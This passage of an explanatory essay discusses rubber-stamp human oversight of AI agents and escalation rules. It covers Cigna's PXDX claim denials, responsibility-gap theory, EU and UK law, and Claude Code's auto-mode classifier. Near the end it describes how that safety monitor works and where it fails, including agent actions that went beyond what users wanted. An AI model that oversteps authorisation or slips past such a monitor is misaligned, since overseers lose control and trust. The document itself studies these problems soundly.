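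The operator didn't know that A had a reliability score of 3, but the score was on the screen. Ignorance usually excuses only people who couldn't reasonably have found out. Checking this order would have taken two minutes, which the operator could have taken from another order. But checking all the orders that arrived in an hour would have taken two hours. So whichever order goes wrong, an accuser can say there was time to check it. It is fair to expect the operator to judge about 30 requests an hour and to pick them sensibly, for instance by order size, but not to assume that the late order should have been among them.

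The operator also has only partial control. They can stop any order, but if they would have approved supplier A even with a reliability score of 1, they aren't deciding on the supplier's merits. This lapse is only partly the operator's doing, because people tend to approve requests reflexively when a company sends them hundreds of similar ones.

The operator could have chosen supplier B with one click, but could only respond to the workload as a whole by letting the backlog grow, rejecting orders unread or complaining to a manager.

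The late delivery doesn't prove that the operator chose badly, since a careful operator who cared enough about saving money would also have bought from A. If the operator did anything wrong, it was approving without judging, and that applies equally to the orders that arrived on time.

### Why the blame lands on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator with limited control can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system at the operator's expense.

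One of her cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo whose own safety features would probably have stopped it in time, but they were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

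The driver bore some of the blame. Video showed her looking down just before the crash, and police said she had been streaming a television show. But researchers had known for decades that people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine that normally works without help. A company that relies on people to do this should expect some of them to look away.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a software error in a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the resulting lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. The purchasing operator is more likely to be blamed than those technicians were, because the score of 3 was visible.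 A late delivery of ball bearings rarely makes the news, so the blame is more likely to come from a manager with the purchase record than from the press.

Experiments on shared control also suggest that the human gets more than an equal share of the blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

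A bad recommendation that the operator fails to catch resembles the case with two mistakes. But the driver in that case faces a single crash, while the operator may have been approving a request every minute for hours. People might excuse the operator if they knew about the workload, but they might not hear about it.

### Whether anyone deserves the blame

Matthias argues that in some cases nobody is responsible. Ordinarily, a machine's manual describes what it will do, so the operator can control it and is responsible for its actions. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. But if a machine keeps learning after delivery, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting.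 Nobody had enough control over the lift to be justly held responsible, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

Matthias argues that we can't always rely on a human to check a machine's output and take responsibility for it. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Nobody would need the program, he says, if an expert were available to check every diagnosis. He adds that people can't supervise a machine that works too fast or handles too many variables for them to follow.

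The purchasing operator is in a similar position, but for a different reason. An agent that recommends a cheap supplier is predictable, but supervising it is impossible because the company employs only one operator. Three operators could judge all 60 requests an hour.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give a method for locating responsibility in such cases. They developed it mainly for autonomous weapons. Merely having a human "in the loop" is not enough for them, because that person may do no more than push a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

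- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, and must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose a large customer starts to fine the purchasing company for late deliveries. If the agent keeps recommending A, the purchases no longer track the company's reasons, even though the operator approves every one. If a manager then adjusts the agent to favour reliable suppliers, the purchases track those reasons again, even if the operator still reads nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, since the relevant reasons can be those of a designer or a policy-maker. On their account, approving every purchase is neither sufficient for control nor always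 necessary.

Tracing comes from cases such as drunk driving. Drunk drivers may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to everyone who designs or operates a system. A pilot should check before a flight that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who fails to check may be responsible for an accident they could no longer prevent. If the pilot checked properly and the designers were at fault, responsibility traces back to the designers.

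The tracing condition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, so there is a responsibility gap. The same could happen at the purchasing company. The operator knows that most approvals go unread but thinks the manager is responsible for the agent's quality. The manager accepts responsibility for purchasing but sees an empty queue and believes that someone judges every order.

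These accounts disagree about the late ball bearings. Matthias's conditions would tend to excuse the operator, and possibly everyone else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would look for an earlier decision, which might be the operator's own decision to accept the workload. They also note that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin must answer for the outcome, and an operator who knowingly approves orders unread is in much the same position. Elish describes where blame tends to go, so she could expect the operator to be blamed even if the others showed that the blame belonged elsewhere.

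Tracing responsibility back to an earlier decision fits overload better than the idea of a responsibility gap does, because somebody chose to send 60 requests an hour to one person. The gap better describes a case like a lift that learns behaviour nobody chose.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Many US states require a health insurer's own doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

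The process was called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna kept a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness, and a program compared claims with the list. If a claim didn't match, the program sent it to one of Cigna's medical directors to deny. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said signing 50 took ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims.

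Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. One of them, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Cigna allowed much longer for other decisions. A later ProPublica story reported that the company's dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorization, a decision on whether to approve care in advance. At four minutes each, Dopke's denials would have taken about 8,000 hours, or two months of full-time work by about 24 doctors.

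One claim Dopke denied was for a $350 blood test. Nick van Terheyden's doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it, but the letter with Dopke's signature said the test was not medically necessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. Van Terheyden then took the case to an independent reviewer, who found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Few patients go that far, and Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

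Cigna settled the trade-off when it chose the tests for the list, before any individual claim reached a doctor. In 2014, officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to it. They estimated this would reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, but would "create a negative customer experience". They added the test. The expected saving was about $135 per rejected claim, while former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Rejecting these claims therefore made financial sense only if the doctors spent almost no time on them.

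Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because the reviews take place after treatment. According to OPB, a public broadcaster in Oregon, Cigna also said that the process gives medical directors more time for complex reviews and shouldn't cost patients anything extra if they use providers in its network. Maya Miller, one of the reporters, agreed that the system automatically approves some claims, but said that the story was about those it denies. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the figures, which come from its internal records.

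PXDX is far simpler than an AI agent, and the doctors were applying a medical standard rather than choosing between suppliers. But their position was close to the purchasing operator's, because they approved in bulk what a program proposed, at a pace their employer had set.

The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with state law. ProPublica also reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, as part of a congressional inquiry, wrote to Cigna that PXDX might be making policyholders pay for care that their insurance should cover. She was extrapolating from Cigna's record on prior authorizations, a different process.

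Patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in a federal court in Sacramento in July 2023, the Associated Press (2023) reported. Cigna's health plans require a medical director to decide what is medically necessary, and the company argued that it had met this requirement because medical directors used its PXDX program. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in March 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he wrote that the plan's wording rules out letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He allowed some claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to continue, but dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, with leave to amend. He also removed three of the six plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PXDX had not handled their cases.

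At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible. In its reply to the court, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the federal law on workplace benefit plans and denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". Another plaintiff withdrew in August 2026, leaving two (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Later that month, the two sides were still questioning witnesses. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they asked that the plaintiffs have until 29 October 2026 to argue that the case should proceed as a class action. The earlier schedule put the trial on 30 November 2027. A second class action over PXDX is under way in Connecticut. More than three years after the first report, the Sacramento court has not decided whether the 1.2 seconds amounted to a review.

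The patients in the Sacramento case are suing Cigna companies over a process that Cigna designed. The press named Dopke and her colleagues, but they are not defendants.

### What European and British law require of a reviewer

Drozd could rely on a health plan that named the person who had to decide. European law has more general rules about human involvement, but they mainly protect individuals, such as loan or job applicants, so few would cover an order of ball bearings.

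Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are made solely by automated processing. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company could have a person rubber-stamp every decision and claim that the decisions are no longer automated. European data protection authorities closed much of this loophole in 2018 guidance, which says that a company can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

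The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored how likely people were to repay, and a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the law, since the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could deny having decided anything. The judgment allows a court to look beyond whoever made the final decision, but it leaves open how much reliance is too much.

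Article 22 still applies, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it to make clearer that companies may automate decisions needed for a contract, even when a human could make them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that humans can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

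Being aware of automation bias doesn't prevent it. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew their computer aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The word "support" in Article 26 may prove more useful, because a court could read it to include enough time. These duties don't bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect in July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

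The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22 with provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that came into force in February 2026. Under these provisions, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This wording makes it harder to pass off a reflex approval as a human decision, but whether a decision is solely automated now matters less. Companies may automate most significant decisions if they tell people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The stricter limits mainly protect sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

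None of these laws limits how many cases a reviewer may handle per hour. To show that a review was only nominal, a claimant would need evidence such as decision times, the reviewer's workload or how often the reviewer changed an outcome. The company usually holds all of this evidence.

### Whether a human reviewer makes matters worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that such policies can do harm. The policies depend on people being able to do this, but Green finds that the evidence suggests they can't. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can adopt one because a human will check its output, and when it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the human. Green would make the agency justify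 using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting it.

Cigna is a company rather than a government agency, but its argument in court followed the pattern Green describes. It cited the doctors' involvement as proof that the process met the rules. The argument failed, at least at that stage, because the plans required a medical director to decide. If the plans had allowed a program to deny claims alone, the patients would have lost the basis of their main surviving claim. A requirement for human review can therefore help people challenge a bad system, if a court is willing to ask whether the review took place.

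Defenders of human approval reply that somebody has to be answerable. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces a 1979 IBM presentation slide stating that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. Elish also thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines can't be. But under Matthias's definition of responsibility, an answerable person must be able to explain their intentions and beliefs. The operator who approved A in four seconds can't explain why the saving was worth the risk of a late delivery. The manager who decided how many requests one person should handle can at least explain that decision. The company can also compensate a customer for the delay without proof that a particular person deserved blame, since some forms of legal liability require much less control than moral or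 criminal responsibility.

Another reply, which follows from van den Hoven's duty to check the working environment in advance, is that operators can refuse an impossible role. This has some force for an operator who is told on the first day to expect 60 requests an hour, but less for one who started at 24 and saw the number rise gradually. Refusing can also put an operator's job at risk. In the story that PNHP reposted, a Cigna medical director named Debby Day recalled colleagues telling her that they couldn't do a good job in four minutes per case. She objected to the pace herself, and Cigna threatened to fire her. It is fairer to ask operators to report what they can't do. If an operator tells the manager that half of the approvals go unread, the manager then knows enough to be responsible for what happens next.

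Responsibility can then move to whoever set the workload. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a philosophical example in which a captain forces a man named Jim to choose which prisoner the captain will shoot, and threatens to shoot them all if Jim refuses. Responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the choice. Two decades after Matthias described the responsibility gap, The Irish Times (2023) reported that he thinks closing it means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

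In a large organisation, it may be hard to find one person who corresponds to the captain. At Cigna, Muney's team built the system, the legal department approved it, other officials extended the list, and somebody designed the scorecards. Each could say that the final decision belonged to the doctors. A company could prevent this by having a named manager sign off, before the agent starts work, on how many requests each operator will get and how long a proper judgement takes. If the operator later receives twice that number, it will be clear whose decision to examine.

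That would not clear the operator completely. By approving an order, the operator lets others believe a person has weighed it, just as van Terheyden's letter implied that a doctor had considered his blood test. An operator who knows that no one has weighed the order, and could safely say so, is responsible for the false impression even if the company is responsible for the trade-off.

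## Choosing which trade-offs to send to the operator

An operator who gets 60 requests an hour but has time for 30 could keep up if the agent settled half the trade-offs itself. The agent would then need a rule for which trade-offs to escalate, or pass to the operator.

### What an answer is worth

A question takes up the operator's time and delays the purchase, and the answer is useful only if it could change what the agent does. The agent should ask when its expected regret from acting alone outweighs the time and delay. Expected regret is the average amount by which the agent's own choice would fall short of the option the operator would pick on reflection.

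Supplier A scores (8, 3) and supplier B scores (5, 7), with weight *w* on saving. A's score minus B's is 7*w* − 4, so A scores higher when *w* is above 4/7. If the agent knows only that the company's weight lies between 0.3 and 0.5, it can buy from B without asking, because B leads by at least half a point throughout that range.

Now suppose *w* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. At the average weight of 0.6, A scores 6.0 and B scores 5.8, so an agent acting alone picks A. That is a mistake if *w* is below 4/7, which has a probability of 3/7. Over that range, the regret falls linearly from 1.2 points at *w* = 0.4 to zero at *w* = 4/7, so it averages 0.6. The expected regret is 3/7 × 0.6, or about 0.26 points.

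If a point is worth £50 on this order, the expected regret is about £13. Two minutes of the operator's time costs £1 at £30 an hour, so the agent should ask. On a small order where a point is worth £2, the expected regret is about 50p, so the agent should buy from A without asking.

This assumes the operator judges the request. If they approve A unread nine times in ten, asking prevents the mistake only one time in ten and is worth about 0.026 points, or £1.29 on the £50 order. Approving unread also takes less of the operator's time, but the order still has to wait, and one more routine prompt strengthens the habit.

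DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule for decisions that are simply right or wrong. An agent that is right with probability *p* loses (1 − *p*) times the cost of a mistake, on average, by acting. It should therefore ask when *p* is below

1 − (cost of asking / cost of a mistake).

If a mistake is given four times the weight of a question, the threshold is 75%. The formula includes only the operator's labour as a drawback of asking, so it holds only if the operator's answer is right. If the operator rubber-stamps a share *r* of requests, a question prevents only 1 − *r* of the mistakes, and the weight of a mistake in the formula must be multiplied by 1 − *r*. With the same fourfold weight and three quarters of requests rubber-stamped, the threshold drops to zero, which means the agent should never ask, however unsure it is.

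If an agent has no idea how likely each weight is, it can value a missing fact by its minimax regret, the worst-case loss of the safest available plan, as Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) do in *From Questions to Decisions*. With *w* between 0.4 and 0.8, A could be up to 1.2 points worse than B, and B up to 1.6 points worse than A, so A is the safer choice and the minimax regret is 1.2. This measure gives a remote possibility as much influence as a likely one, so an agent that uses it will ask more often.

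Both measures assign zero value to facts that matter a great deal but don't affect the choice. In one planning task from Tang and colleagues, a sweet manufacturer's records contain an out-of-date price for glucose syrup. The correct price lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. But the best blend of ingredients is the same at either price, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it.

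### Simpler triggers and what they miss

Designers often use simpler triggers for escalation. The agent might ask the operator when the stakes are high, when it can't undo the action, when it is unsure of the operator's values, or when different plausible weightings of the competing goals would lead to different choices.

The table applies three of these to suppliers A and B, assuming a question costs £1. The stakes trigger is met if a point is worth more than £100. The uncertainty trigger is met if the range of plausible weights is wider than 0.3, and the disagreement trigger is met if A wins at some of those weights and B at others.

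| Value of a point | Plausible weights on saving | Expected regret of acting alone | Stakes | Uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | 0.3 to 0.5 | £0 | Asks | Acts | Acts |
| £500 | 0.55 to 0.59 | £15 | Asks | Acts | Asks |
| £50 | 0.6 to 1.0 | £0 | Acts | Asks | Acts |
| £50 | 0.4 to 0.8 | £13 | Acts | Asks | Asks |
| £2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | £0.51 | Acts | Asks | Asks |

The stakes trigger sends the operator a large order with an obvious answer and misses the £13 question on a medium-sized one. The uncertainty trigger misses a near-tie on a large order. The disagreement trigger does best here, with one needless question about an order too small to matter.

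Checking whether the weightings disagree can miss problems, because they all use the same scores. If B's reliability score is two years out of date, every weighting can agree on B and be wrong. Weighted sums can also miss a buyer's minimum requirements. If supplier D at (6, 5) is available, all weights between 0.3 and 0.5 rank B first, but the earlier buyer who insisted on reliability of at least 5 and then wanted the largest saving would take D.

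An uncertainty trigger works only if the agent can detect its own uncertainty. According to *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), people's stated preferences leave out trade-offs that they notice when they see concrete options. A manager who has written "reliability comes first" may still want the less reliable option after seeing the price of the more reliable one, and an agent that has read the instruction has no reason to doubt it. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) studied agents that pass work to other agents and proved a limit on the excess cost. The limit depends on calibration, meaning how well an agent's estimated chance of success matches its real one. The main failure in that analysis is a "confidently wrong" prediction, which never triggers a request.

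Irreversibility is a sensible trigger for asking the operator, because the operator can correct a reversible decision afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes in its calculation what the agent learns about the user's wishes by acting when the user can object. If the operator can cancel an order free of charge for a day, the agent could buy from A and wait for an objection. But an operator who approves requests without reading them is unlikely to read the notice of a completed purchase either. The trigger also misses decisions that the company can reverse only after the harm has happened. The company can switch from A to B next month, but that won't recover the production it lost when the bearings came late.

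Combining triggers brings the agent closer to the original rule. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise fixed confidence thresholds because such thresholds need tuning for each task and may not account for the stakes. Their agent weighs the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it requires of the user. In tests that included flight booking and medical diagnosis, the agent consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. The result still depends on the value the agent assigns to the user's effort, which should rise as the operator gets busier.

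### Whether an agent can recognise a hard choice

The calculations above assume that the company has a value for *w* that the agent doesn't know. When options are incommensurable, no such value exists. Wang argues that agents designed as optimisers cannot identify these cases, because their calculations don't distinguish incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones.

A single weighted score always ranks one supplier above the other or ties them. The Pareto front contains both suppliers, A and B, whether the company finds them incommensurable, is exactly indifferent between them, or strongly prefers one.

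Wang argues that entropy doesn't identify hard choices either. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its probabilities over the options, so a 50/50 split has high entropy and a 90/10 split has low entropy. But an even split can also occur because the options are equally good or because the agent is missing information.

These cases call for different responses. If A and B are equal, the agent can pick either. If it lacks a fact, it should look it up or ask for it. If the options are incommensurable and a lot depends on the choice, the company may want a person to deliberate. An agent that can't separate these cases will send the operator some choices between equal options and settle some hard choices by itself.

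The regret rule has the same problem. Suppose the company regards every weight from 0.4 to 0.8 as reasonable. Then the agent has no true weight to get wrong, so the 0.26 points are not an expected loss. Choosing either supplier would be reasonable, and under the regret rule there is nothing to gain by asking. A company that wants people to make its hard choices therefore needs a reason other than regret, such as the view that only someone with authority should decide how much reliability to give up for a lower price.

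### An ensemble of weightings

As a possible remedy, Wang suggests giving the agent several scoring models with slightly different weights, which he compares to jurors who must be unanimous. If every model ranks the same option first, the agent prefers that option. If every model scores two options as equal, the agent is indifferent. If their rankings differ, the choice is hard.

If the models' weights span the range from 0.5 to 0.65 used earlier, the models rank A and B differently, and still do after a small improvement to A, so the ensemble passes the small-improvement test.

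Wang expects an ensemble to be slower and need more computation than a single model, and does not claim to have tested whether it is feasible. For a purchasing agent with two scores per supplier, the extra computation would be negligible, because the agent only has to check the weightings at the two ends of the range. The gap between two suppliers' weighted scores changes linearly with *w*, so a supplier that wins at both ends wins everywhere in between. The extra computation becomes a problem if each juror is a large neural network.

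A harder problem is where the weights come from. Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimisation, which assumes that one set of weights is correct but the designer doesn't know which. But the models can disagree in the same way in either case. If the company has declared that any weight from 0.5 to 0.65 is acceptable, a split between the models shows that A and B are incommensurable. If the agent has estimated that range from past purchases, the same split may only show that it doesn't know what the company wants. The ensemble can identify hard choices only after someone has decided which weights are permissible, and that decision also determines how many requests reach the operator.

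Even an agent that identified hard choices perfectly shouldn't escalate them all. Wang concedes that escalating can defeat the purpose of having an agent, as it would in a self-driving car. He lists three ways to deal with a hard choice: defer to a human, pick arbitrarily, or let the agent resolve it by revising its own objectives. He says no known technology can revise its objectives the way people do, and an agent free to change them might drift away from ours. Picking at random is fast and takes little effort, but he thinks it is inappropriate for some serious choices. This suggests that the purchasing company's agent could combine triggers, escalating when the weightings give different answers and a lot depends on the order, and picking at random when they differ about something minor.

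### Language models that say a choice is hard

Many current agents run on language models, which can describe a choice as hard. Wang considers this objection and replies that a language model choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona is role-playing a decision-maker by predicting text, since it has no holiday to enjoy and no money to save. He adds that studies of how models choose assume a definite preference or indifference between every pair of options, so they couldn't have found incommensurability.

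A model might still learn to predict which choices people find hard. Wang accepts this in theory but doubts that anyone could collect the data, because respondents would have to distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that existing data has a related problem, because researchers often make people choose between options they can't compare, and people may then fall back on a secondary criterion or choose partly at random.

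Some evidence fits Wang's view. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models' choices between investment portfolios satisfy the axioms of utility theory. Most models satisfied completeness, the axiom that incommensurability violates, almost perfectly. But the test read each choice from a single token, roughly one word, which leaves a model little room to express that neither portfolio is better. All but one of the open-weight models also favored, to some degree, whichever option came first.

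Models behave differently when they can answer at length. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) gave them 20 choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With nothing relevant stored about the user, the models decided for them in only 0–3% of answers. This is close to what Wang says an optimiser can't do. But the behaviour was fragile. After the researchers planted a preference, DeepSeek named an option without mentioning the trade-off in 95% of answers and Gemini did so in 80%, while Haiku ignored the planted line. A stored preference for short answers alone made Gemini decide for the user in 38% of cases.

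These results weaken the practical side of Wang's argument more than the philosophical side. A model that lays out both kinds of insurance may just have recognised that it doesn't know the user's priorities, which is ordinary uncertainty. That would often be enough for escalation, because the question would reach the right person. The larger worry is that a line in its memory can stop the agent from asking the question, and the user may never see that line.

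### Whether current agents ask at the right moments

Most 2026 benchmarks test whether agents ask for missing facts. They provide little evidence about choices between incommensurable values, but missing facts should be the easier case because they have a right answer.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary pieces of information in each. Agents could ask a simulated human, who answered only questions about that information. With complete information, the four models solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 39%.

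On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59%, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Asking everything at the start wouldn't solve the problem, because many gaps appear only once the work is under way. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

Newer models have the same weakness. Tang and colleagues paired facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding facts that don't. In a task about door-to-door rides, for example, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't. An agent that understands its own plan should ask mostly about the first kind. Three of the four models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't, and the fourth asked almost no questions. On one group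 of large tasks, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task there but learned only 37% of the facts it needed.

The operators in that comparison were simulated, but Tang and colleagues modelled them on 79 sessions with human participants. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, people often rejected it without saying what was wrong, and 43% of their replies left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. Benchmarks with simulated users who give more information may therefore make escalation look more useful than it would be with a busy operator.

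Other tests suggest that some agents ask too rarely. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of information tasks (23.0% and 11.8%). Across the whole benchmark, the models asked 609 questions, of which 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said. *iPrefBench* (2026) found that agents on mobile phones word their questions well when they ask, but often fail to notice that they need to.

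DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how accurate a prediction must be before a model will act on it rather than escalate. They told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then let each model choose. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to escalate at an accuracy of about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at about 91%. Two other models leaned toward escalating even at the highest accuracies. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold, so a company that replaces its agent's model could double the operator's queue or nearly empty it without changing any instructions.

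Training can correct some of this. One small model learned to calculate the expected cost before deciding and then followed the rule almost perfectly, even on a type of decision it hadn't trained on. But the researchers supplied the accuracy figure, and without it the model made figures up and its score fell to about 84%. Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions, and the gains carried over between programming and database work. Even agents that follow a threshold well still need a trustworthy estimate of how likely they are to be wrong, and for trade-offs that estimate has to come from the operator's own considered choices.

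### Claude Code's auto mode as a filter

Claude Code's auto mode is an example of selective escalation in a widely used product. A second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

Anthropic lets the agent read files, search, and edit files inside the project without a classifier check, partly because programmers can review such edits later. The classifier checks most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, against more than 20 rules. These cover irreversible deletion, sending private data outside, weakening security, using credentials the agent happened to find, and skipping required reviews.

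The check starts with a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. The classifier then reasons through whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the full process blocked 0.4%. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.

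A blocked action usually goes back to the agent with the reason, rather than to the user. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. Users can also set their own triggers by writing explicit "ask" and "deny" rules. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that the software applies these rules before the classifier.

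Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the commands in the study with planted commands, and that the testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have raised the total to 89.6%, so human review of this quality adds almost nothing for plainly dangerous commands.

The filter does worse on subtler cases, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" may not mean that the agent can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

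### Why a danger filter does not judge values

A danger filter checks whether an action is harmful and whether the user authorised it, but settling a trade-off requires comparing the action with its alternatives. Orders to supplier A and supplier B are equally safe and equally authorised, so the filter will allow both or block both. It could hold every order for approval, but it couldn't pick out those where different plausible weightings of the company's priorities would favour different suppliers.

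Software has the same kind of trade-off. An agent might store copies of data to make a website faster, even though visitors would sometimes see an old version. The change isn't destructive, and because it is an edit inside the project, auto mode allows it without running the classifier.

Manual prompts don't pick out the decisions that depend on the operator's values either. *Hedwig* (2026), which tested whether coding agents check in when their users would want them to, left Claude Code's permission prompts out of its count because they appear regardless of the user's instructions. Users get the same prompts whether or not they care how the code is organised. Replacing those prompts with a filter therefore removes little judgement about values, but it frees up attention that the operator could spend on trade-offs, if the agent has some other way of finding them.

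### Small trade-offs that add up

An agent that follows the regret rule never asks about a trade-off whose expected regret is less than the cost of asking. If it makes 200 such choices a day with an expected regret of 80p each, the company loses £160 a day on average. Asking would cost £1 per choice, or £200 a day, so the rule is right about each choice taken separately.

Judging each case separately goes wrong when the cases share a cause. If all 200 choices depend on the same unknown weight, one £1 question could prevent most of the £160 loss. The agent should then compare the cost of asking with the total regret an answer would prevent, which depends on how far one decision can cover others.

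Harm can also grow faster than the number of cases. One late delivery may barely affect a factory with spare parts in stock, but ten in the same month could stop production. No single order from A would cross the threshold, so the company could have the agent keep a running total of the reliability it has given up, adding, for instance, four points each time it buys from A instead of B, and escalate when the total reaches a limit. Auto mode has a similar, simple counter, but it counts blocked actions rather than small losses from the actions it allows.

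### Auditing the decisions nobody sees

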